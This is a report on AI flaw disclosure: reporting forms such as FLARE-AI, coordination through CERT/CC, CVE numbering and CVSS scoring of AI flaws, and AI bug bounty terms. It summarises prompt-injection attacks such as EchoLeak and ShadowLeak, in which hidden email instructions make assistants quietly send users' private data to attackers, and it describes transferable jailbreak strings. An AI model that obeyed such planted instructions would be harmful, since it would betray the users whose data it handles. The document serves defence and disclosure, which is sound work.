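| Reporting system | What it accepts | Fields (required / total) | Anonymous? | Shares with others? | Route to publication? |
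|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 / 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 / 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 / 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 / 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 / 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 / 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
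| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 / 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 / 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 / 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | The same | 7 / 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public repository | The same | 9 / 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | The same | 7 / 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

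The count of eight systems for sharing probably overstates how much developers share. Longpre and colleagues counted a system if its operator had a process for sharing, but they found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. A developer gains little by helping a rival, and sharing a report risks revealing its own problems.

The survey and interviews pointed to five problems. The channels are hard to find, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them. It is often unclear what a channel accepts, and each organisation uses its own categories of flaw and harm. The forms also omit facts that would speed up repairs. Most collect only the model's name, but Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies'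 products.

The fourth problem is the lack of coordination. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients say they need to know this to decide which reports are urgent. Finally, few reporting systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. A researcher who attaches such material from a model's output to prove a flaw could be committing a crime.

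### From one form to many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built the open-source software FLARE-AI to address these problems. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and bug bounty companies. Some security researchers used early versions to report real flaws. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so the form has up to 30 fields, of which six are required, and hides questions that do not apply.

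The form has eight steps. In the first, the finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process stops and the form directs the finder to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine whether the finder reports a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (conditions that could lead to an incident).

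In the second step, the finder identifies the affected systems and can add contact details. The finder then states the kind of harm and who suffers it, before giving a detailed description, evidence and plans for publication. The software also suggests which of the developer's policies the flaw may breach. In a sample report about an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model, the finder rates the severity as high, explains how to reproduce the attack and plans to publish within 30 days.

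In the eighth step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The software preselects recipients based on the finder's earlier answers. A report naming a particular model goes to its developer, and one describing a security flaw goes to coordinators such as CERT/CC as well. The report is in JSON-LD, a format that recipients can load into their own systems without retyping anything. FLARE-AI does not store the report by default. Finders who prefer to contact developers themselves can stop after downloading it.

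Much of the routing is still only planned. Longpre and colleagues describe a choice of dozens of recipients, but the demo released on 1 July 2026 could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). No results yet show whether the system increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs. It does not prepare submissions for regulators, so a company that uses it must still file any legally required reports.

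### Who would coordinate the response

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but somebody has to check it, find other affected companies and agree on a publication date. CERT/CC has the most experience of this and runs the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where finders and vendors can work on a case together. VINCE now accepts reports from FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team at the university review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

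CERT/CC has handled AI cases before. In 2019 it published a notice about a malware detector from the security company Cylance, after researchers found a way to make the detector accept malicious files as safe. But its own form is for vulnerabilities, so it suits a report about a hijacked agent better than one about the unfair hiring model.

Mozilla's 0DIN runs a bug bounty and coordinates between finders and vendors, and it accepts reports of flaws in any company's AI systems. Incident databases help researchers see which problems recur. AIID collects incidents that have already appeared in the news, while AVID and AIAAIC catalogue failures and harms. A finder who wants a flaw fixed before it becomes public needs a coordinator instead. Some governments, including the Netherlands, use the OECD's framework to share information internally.

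CERT/CC may not have enough staff for a larger role. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) covers Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software bugs, which also depends on VINCE. In the article, Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist and chief executive of Luta Security, says that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. AI flaws sent through FLARE-AI would join the same queue, which machine-written reports may lengthen further.

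### One flaw and ten developers

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes shopping agents send their users' delivery addresses to a stranger. The attack works on models from ten developers. Seven run their models only on their own servers, and the other three publish open-weight models.

Today, the researcher may have tested only one agent and will probably report the flaw only to its developer. That developer adds a filter and closes the case, and the other nine developers hear nothing. A more diligent researcher tests all ten models and completes ten forms. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. One developer may treat the report as a vulnerability while another sends it to the team that handles offensive content. Each may also propose a different publication date.

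In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues created strings of text that jailbroke open-weight models, and found that the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. They contacted OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic themselves before publishing. Their warnings reached the best-known developers, but not the many companies that had built products on open-weight models.

With full routing, the researcher would name the ten models on one FLARE-AI form, and the developers and CERT/CC would each receive a copy. CERT/CC would confirm the attack, look for other affected models and products, and bring the companies together in VINCE. Each developer could then test the attack on its own systems and report how often it succeeds. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team at Carnegie Mellon, argues that the search for other affected models and products is the main gain, because people who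 find a flaw in one model rarely check whether other vendors share it.

### Who decides when to publish

Nobody can impose an embargo on all ten developers. The researcher can publish at any time, unless the terms of a bug bounty or another agreement forbid it. Each developer can decide when to repair its own model but cannot make the others hurry. Longpre and Appel would let the coordination centre set the date, but a voluntary centre could not punish anyone who disclosed the flaw earlier, so the embargo would last only as long as every party kept to it.

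The centre would still need a default date for publishing a flaw. Letting the fastest developer choose the date could expose users of the other nine models, while waiting for the slowest could let one unresponsive company keep the flaw secret indefinitely. A fixed deadline like Project Zero's would be a compromise. For years CERT/CC's default was 45 days after the first report, with exceptions. The same approach could work for AI if developers had to give a specific reason for an extension, such as a repair that was already in testing.

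An embargo is in one respect easier for AI models on company servers than for ordinary software. When curl released its fix, anyone could compare the old and new code to find the bug. A developer that adds a filter to its own servers publishes no code to compare, so seven developers can make repairs on different days with less risk of revealing the attack.

The flaw is harder to handle in the three open-weight models, because their developers can release improved versions but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication will never protect all of those copies. A long embargo could make things worse, because the companies running them need a warning before they can add a filter or remove an agent's access to customer addresses. The developers don't know who many of these companies are, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

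One solution is to publish in stages. On the agreed date, the centre could announce which models are affected, what the attack does and how operators can limit the damage, but withhold the attack's exact text. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest made a similar choice when they published only attacks that had failed on every closed model. Without the text, outside researchers cannot test whether the repairs work, but the centre could partly address this by giving it to a few independent testers.

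Some leading open-weight models are developed in China. Where China's two-day reporting rule applies, telling a Chinese company about a flaw under embargo may also mean telling the Chinese government. Leaving the company out would keep the flaw secret but leave its users unprotected. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and their paper does not resolve this problem.

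### American plans for sharing information

A disclosure centre handles flaws that somebody wants repaired, but companies also need to know which attacks criminals are using. Many industries share warnings about these attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office.

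There is still no sign that the centre has opened. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In the meantime, companies can use CISA's (2025) playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government.

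Unlike FLARE-AI, which deals with flaws in AI systems, Gold Eagle deals with bugs that AI finds in ordinary programs. President Trump ordered it in June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the Treasury to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It opened in mid-July. Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI could work together, since both use VINCE.

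American companies also worry about legal risk when they share information with each other or the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits if they share threat information under its rules. But the law was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If Congress lets it lapse, company lawyers will have good reason to advise against taking part in any new centre.

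In August 2026, an industry alliance of more than 120 organisations published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to share information within set periods, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

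Reports of near misses could be especially useful for agents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that ordinary disclosure suits agents badly because there is often no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. If an agent almost follows a hidden instruction but a permission check stops it, no harm is done and its owner has little reason to tell anyone. Other companies could still learn from the attempt. SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers will have to persuade companies to reveal embarrassing events that they could keep to themselves.

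### Objections to a shared system

Telling more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with ten recipients and 45 percent with thirty. Storing reports centrally adds the risk of theft. In a warning about Gold Eagle, Moussouris called a collection of unfixed vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries", and the same would apply to a collection of transferable attacks on AI agents.

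Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that FLARE-AI does not centrally store reports and lets the finder choose the recipients. That protects FLARE-AI itself, but the recipients still hold copies, and VINCE has to keep cases to coordinate them. Keeping the report from nine developers is also risky, because their users stay exposed if an attacker finds the same flaw. A coordinator can lower the first risk without taking on the second by sending the full attack only to companies that need it to fix the flaw and a general warning to the rest.

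Experience with software suggests that large embargoes can work, though imperfectly. In June 2017, researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that exposed private data on most of the world's computers. Chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies prepared fixes in secret for seven months. The flaws became public six days before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux. By then many of the companies had fixes ready.

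Another objection is that "flaw" is too broad. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, a flaw can breach a policy that is "explicit or implicit", so almost anything a user dislikes about a chatbot could count. Analysts who have to read complaints about a model's tone have less time to investigate stolen data. The reply is that the form can accept every report and sort them afterwards, because its opening questions separate security flaws from other complaints. That seems right for collecting reports, provided that each recipient can choose which kinds it receives. An incident database can record a report about the hiring model even if CERT/CC does not investigate it. Someone still has to judge whether the hiring model is flawed, and FLARE-AI has no equivalent of the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed.

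Critics can also object that the categories contain value judgements. A form that lists harm to reputation but not harm to trust in elections makes complaints about reputation easier to file and count. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to one user but serious harm across a society, so the form now has separate ratings for individual and social severity. The developers of FLARE-AI admit that their categories reflect particular views of risk. They took their list of harms from AIAAIC and their list of flaws from OWASP. The software is open source, so others can substitute their own lists.

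Substituting other categories only partly answers the objection. If every organisation does it, their reports become hard to compare again, which is one of the problems FLARE-AI was meant to solve. A better compromise would be to standardise the facts, such as the model, the date, the input and how often the attack worked, and let each recipient classify the harm. Recipients would probably all classify the shopping agent's flaw the same way. The choice of categories matters much more for the hiring model, because the developer and the rejected applicants may disagree about what counts as fair.

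## Naming and scoring AI vulnerabilities

Software security uses CVE identifiers to name flaws, so that coordinators and affected companies can all refer to a flaw by the same name. It uses CVSS scores to help companies decide how urgent a flaw is. Both systems suit products that customers install and update, so they fit some AI flaws well and others badly.

### How a flaw gets a number

A CVE identifier lets people find everything written about one flaw. After curl published CVE-2023-38545, a hospital's IT staff could search their inventory for the number and check whether their Linux supplier's patch covered it. But they could not tell from the number what to fix first, a limitation Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed at a July 2026 forum, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026).

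CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products. OpenAI is a CNA, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

CNAs follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules' definition of a vulnerability covers the usual harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

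The CNA whose remit best fits the flaw, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the number. Finders have less leverage while a flaw is secret, because they have to go through a dispute procedure if the maker denies that it is a vulnerability.

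Each vulnerability that somebody could fix independently gets its own number. Products get separate numbers unless they share the faulty code. If one web page hijacked shopping agents from ten developers, the vulnerabilities would probably get ten numbers, because the developers trained their models separately.

Counting vulnerabilities is harder when many companies build agents on one of those models. Each vulnerable agent gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use the model, and a single number covers them all if there isn't. CNAs would have to decide whether tight permissions can make a hijackable model secure to use, and should assign separate numbers if they are unsure.

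After an incomplete fix, a CNA may assign the remaining weakness a new CVE number or keep the old one. Almost every repair to a model is incomplete, so one developer could use a single number for years while another issued a new one every month. CVE counts are therefore a poor guide to which assistant is safer.

### Which AI flaws qualify

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may not decide whether to assign a CVE ID solely because a product uses AI. They apply the general definition of a vulnerability, which some flaws in AI products meet and others don't.

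A bug in the software around a model can be recorded like any other software bug. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in the coding platform GitLab under the category for products that put unsafe input into a model's prompt. The record gives the affected versions, such as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so customers who run GitLab on their own servers can tell whether to upgrade.

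A prompt injection in a hosted assistant qualifies as a vulnerability if it has a security impact, for example if it makes the assistant send private email to a stranger. Getting hostile text past a filter is not enough. CNAs should not count a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug.

A jailbreak usually doesn't qualify for a CVE, because a user who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden has not read anyone else's data or broken into anything. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels.

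The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models themselves should almost never get CVE numbers. It compares a model to a database. If an attacker types commands into a web form and the application passes them to the database, the fault lies in the application, because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA also asks whether a number would help users fix a particular model or only repeat that all models are open to a kind of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify the corrupted file and stop using it.

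NVIDIA's comparison with databases is weak, because language models lack the separation of commands from data that protects databases. Models also differ in how well they resist attacks. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so customers could protect themselves by switching. But a success rate would help them choose a model far more than a CVE number, which only records that a flaw exists. NVIDIA's conclusion is therefore still reasonable for most jailbreaks.

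The CVE programme's AI working group takes a similar view. In October 2025 it presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers (CVE Board, 2025). The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outside attacker could steal this information by sending the employee one email. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the employee's question, hidden instructions in the email made Copilot pick out sensitive material and send it to the attacker's server. The answer did not mention the email, so the employee had little reason to suspect a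 theft.

Aim reported the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, to Microsoft that month. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory and Aim's research appeared on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

As far as anyone knows, the disclosure prevented harm, but it was slow. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have passed by 1 May at the latest, possibly while Copilot was still vulnerable.

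The repair also appears to have been partial. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages and began removing some content that the attack relied on. These measures block a route for stolen data, but they don't make the model better at telling instructions from content. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could leak information and had the same severity ratings (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025).

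EchoLeak is easy to look up only for people who already know its CVE number. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general category for injection rather than the specific one for prompts, so anyone who searches only the specific category will miss the best-known case. According to that category's guidance, which CIRCL reproduces, indirect injections and jailbreaks may belong elsewhere. Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to find the relevant entries for *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study of AI flaws in the catalogue from 2021 to 2025.

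### Working out EchoLeak's score

A CVSS score starts with a vector, a string of choices that describe the vulnerability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the vector from a separate assessment by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. Both vectors use CVSS 3.1, in which most choices have a fixed weight.

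| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Must a user do something? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component's security authority? | Yes: scope changed | No: scope unchanged |
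| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

Microsoft's score follows in four steps:

1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
2. The three losses combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
3. With changed scope, impact is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717.
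4. The sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 for the changed scope, is 9.29. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3, or "critical".

For NVD's vector, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the same exploitability gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" rating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same two scores.

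Scope makes the biggest difference, since changing it alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6, while changing only the loss of integrity would raise it to 8.2. Microsoft's scope rating makes sense if Copilot and the mailboxes it reads are separate systems, and NVD's if they are one. Rating the loss of integrity as low is also defensible, because the attacker influenced what Copilot wrote.

Both scorers also scored the attack as needing no user action, although an employee has to ask Copilot something. Counting that question as an action would lower the score to 8.2 with Microsoft's vector and to 6.5, or "medium", with NVD's. The same flaw can therefore fall into any of three severity levels, depending on how scorers settle three points on which they can reasonably disagree.

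Different flaws can also get the same score. Intruder, a security company, lists another Copilot flaw with a score of 9.3. That one requires a user to act, but it does more damage to integrity. A company that sorts its repairs only by score would treat the two as equally urgent without seeing what led to each score.

### What CVSS cannot express

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. It rates attack complexity as low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A prompt injection that works once in 200 attempts fits neither description well. Changing EchoLeak's attack complexity from low to high would cut its score from 9.3 to 7.5, and the metric has no intermediate value.

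Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that anyone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, not the chance that an attempt will work. It also handles hosted services poorly. GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists an EPSS estimate of 7.2 percent for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026. Microsoft had repaired the service 18 months earlier, and no customer had an old copy that attackers could target.

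The harm from an injection also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose an attacker can hijack three agents built on the same model, each without any action from a user. The first answers questions from a public list of opening hours, so the attacker can only falsify its answers, and the flaw scores 5.3. The second reads email, as Copilot does, and the flaw scores 9.3. The third can also change and delete a company's files, which raises the score to 10. No single score for the model would be right for all three. CVSS lets customers adjust a published score for their own circumstances, but they can only do this if they know what their agent can reach.

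Finally, a score describes a product at one moment. Users of curl can check whether they have version 8.4.0, but the version field in EchoLeak's record contains only a dash. A CNA can give dates instead, which helps if the flaw was fixed on a known day. Dates help less if the developer changes the model every week, because a flaw that scored 9.3 on Monday may be harmless by Friday or may have returned in an update.

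### Scores designed for AI

CVSS 4.0, the newest version, was published in 2023 and fixes one of these problems by replacing the question about scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. Under it, Microsoft and NVD would have had to say where they thought EchoLeak's damage occurred. It still doesn't rate how often an attack succeeds.

An early version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from 2025, rates an agent from 0 to 10 on features such as its autonomy, tools and memory, and averages that rating with the flaw's CVSS score. It then adjusts the average for evidence of exploitation. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in an agent rated 5 would get about 7.2 before the adjustment.

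AIVSS takes more account of what an agent can do, but its averaging gives a lower score to a flaw that exposes every employee's email if the assistant has little autonomy, even though the attacker steals just as much. Scorers also have more to disagree about because they rate ten separate features, and none of these ratings measures how often an attack works.

Little public evidence suggests that anyone uses AIVSS to decide which flaws to fix. Microsoft and NVD scored EchoLeak with CVSS, and Microsoft used it again for the Copilot flaw in October. Buyers, scanners and contracts already use CVSS scores, so a new system would have to be much better to replace CVSS.

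Microsoft also has its own severity scale for AI flaws, which uses written descriptions instead of a formula. Broadly, it rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act for that user without any interaction. The scale is cruder than AIVSS but easier to apply consistently. Publishing the agent's permissions and the attack's success rate beside the CVSS score would help more than another formula.

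### When customers have nothing to patch

A developer that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and for years the CVE rules made this normal. Under a 2019 rule, a cloud vulnerability could get a CVE number only if customers or other companies had to act, as Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains.

Critics called such repairs silent patching. In June 2022, Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, accused Microsoft of silently fixing one of two flaws that Tenable had reported in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and of playing down the risk, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers*.

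Under rules the CVE programme changed in 2024, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign a number to any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to do anything. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would assign numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, which is why EchoLeak has one. The rule is only a recommendation, however, and OpenAI generally does not assign numbers to flaws on its own servers.

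The best argument for publishing a flaw that has already been fixed is that the fix does not undo an earlier theft. Security Point Break (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Power Pages, a hosted website builder, before the company fixed it in 2025. Customers who learn of such a flaw can check their logs for signs of a break-in, review who has access to what, and warn people whose data may have been stolen.

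Customers of AI agents may depend even more on the developer. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect private data from a user's inbox and send it to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data left from the service's side, so a company's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. Under the policy it published that November, OpenAI would not normally assign a CVE number to such a flaw. A researcher who had made the flaw public could still request one, and the CVE programme's supervising organisations would then have to consider the request.

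Because Microsoft published numbers for both EchoLeak and the October flaw, customers can also see that Copilot had two serious leaks within five months and ask what the company has changed. Other developers can test whether their assistants have similar weaknesses.

Opponents reply that security teams already have more CVEs than they can handle, and that a record requiring no action wastes their time. Microsoft accepts that some customers feel this way, so it lets them filter out such records. This option, along with the CVE programme's special tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, largely answers the objection.

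The complaint that numbering flaws penalizes honest companies is harder to answer. A company that publishes 20 flaws looks less secure than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival had 50. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers when the fix has only made an injection less likely to succeed, because they know where to keep trying. And if every change that improved a model's resistance needed a number, developers would produce many records from which customers would learn very little.

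Developers could avoid most of that clutter by assigning a CVE number to a flaw only when an outsider could have used it to read customers' data or act in their name. They could report gradual improvements in resistance to attacks with their other test results. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would both get numbers under this rule. The CVE programme only recommends publication, so developers can gain an advantage by staying silent. Large customers could remove that advantage by writing the rule into their contracts.

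## What AI bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

Finders aren't paid for getting a flaw a CVE number. Payment depends on the rules of the company's bug bounty programme, so people who hunt for flaws for a living naturally look for the kinds that earn a bounty. Most of the big AI companies pay for an injection that steals a user's data. They pay for jailbreaks only in a few narrow cases, and almost never for a false or biased answer.

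### How a bounty works

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* sets the terms under which a researcher could be rewarded for, for example, building a web page that makes the Copilot assistant in the Edge browser send a user's private details to a stranger.

The flaw first has to be in scope. Copilot in Edge is eligible, but flaws in the OpenAI model behind it are out of scope, and researchers have to report those to OpenAI. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a flaw is in the model or the software around it.

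The researcher then has to show that the attack works on the latest version of the product. Microsoft also asks for the conversation's ID so that its staff can find the exchange. It bases the payment on its own assessment of the flaw's severity, the type of flaw, and the quality of the report. The table shows three of the fourteen types on Microsoft's list, and each cell gives the range of payments from a poor report to a good one.

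| Kind of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000–$20,000 | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Information disclosure | $4,000–$12,000 | $2,000–$6,000 | $500–$2,000 |
| Inference manipulation (changing a model's response to a request) | $2,000–$8,000 | $1,250–$4,000 | $250–$1,000 |

A well-written report of the leak would earn $12,000 if Microsoft rated it critical and treated it as information disclosure, but at most $8,000 if Microsoft treated it as inference manipulation. Microsoft decides which awards a report qualifies for and pays the highest one.

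Bounty programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, because the company learns nothing new from a second report. Microsoft also excludes flaws that are already public and "categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Read strictly, the second exclusion could cover every prompt injection, since companies that build agents are always looking for broad defences against them.

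The last term, the right to publish, differs between programs. Google requires reasonable notice before publication as a condition of payment, but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose afterwards. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote "We buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the company's first year of paying for flaws in generative AI. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This protects the public if the jailbreak extracts dangerous information. But if it also works on other companies' models, the researcher who found it is best placed to warn those companies and needs Anthropic's consent to do so.

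### When a flaw appears only some of the time

The curl bug was easy to reproduce, but Google's staff often can't reproduce a reported flaw in an AI model, even when the report includes a clear video of the bad behaviour. Brown and Jaycox explain that closely related models respond differently, and that a flaw can vanish and return as Google adjusts a model. When an attempt fails, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

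Setting a minimum success rate is one way to limit this work. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that pays for reports of text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time.

The rule is imprecise because the announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40 percent would pass 37 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would fail 17 percent of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but take longer.

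A bigger problem is that risk depends on more than the success rate. An attack that works 60 percent of the time but can reach only ten people, because each has to open an unusual type of file, would hijack about six agents. An attack that works only 2 percent of the time would hijack about 200 if a criminal emailed it to 10,000 people, yet OpenAI's threshold would admit only the first attack. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold "far too high of a burden" and suggests that a single success might be enough.

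That goes too far the other way, because a company would then have to investigate every fluke. Under a better rule, the finder would report the number of successes and attempts, and the reward would depend on how many people the attack could harm. The company would still need a minimum, but could set it in expected victims. OpenAI's programme may already have some flexibility. According to the post, its detailed rules accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show they are not flukes.

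Randomness in model output also makes duplicate reports harder to identify. Two reports about ordinary software usually describe the same flaw if one patch fixes both. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness in a model, but no shared line of code can confirm it, and retraining may stop one and not the other. Brown and Jaycox give this as a reason for not paying for jailbreaks, because Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw.

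Anthropic avoids much of this difficulty by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. It gives accepted participants a fixed set of harmful questions about biology and grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy. A participant whose jailbreak works on only one question gets little or nothing. The company still has to decide whether a jailbreak is new, but it has far fewer jailbreaks to compare.

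### From bias bounties to security bounties

The first proposals for AI bounties were broader than most of today's programmes. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, recommended that developers try paying outsiders for evidence of bias and safety problems, as software companies paid for security bugs.

In the summer of 2021, Twitter released the code of an algorithm it had used to crop users' photographs and offered prizes for showing whom it harmed. Bogdan Kulynych, who won the first prize of $3,500, generated variations of artificial faces and found that the algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured English text over Arabic script. These were statistical findings about the algorithm's general behaviour, so Twitter's judges didn't have to decide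 whether a single bad crop was a bug.

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against harmful AI, published a study of what such programmes could learn from software security. Josh Kenway and his co-authors argued that bounties could help uncover algorithmic harms, but that companies would have to accept reports of social as well as technical problems and involve the affected communities. A person with no security training may be the first to notice that a system treats people like them unfairly. Twitter never repeated its contest, and new management dismissed the team behind it in November 2022.

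### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods conducted the most thorough study of AI companies' disclosure policies. They merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. The sample includes the best-known model developers as well as makers of AI applications and data science tools, but leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

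Piao and colleagues searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and a standard file that many sites use to publish a security contact. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36 percent). About 40 percent paid for valid reports, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and 8 percent gave only a contact address.

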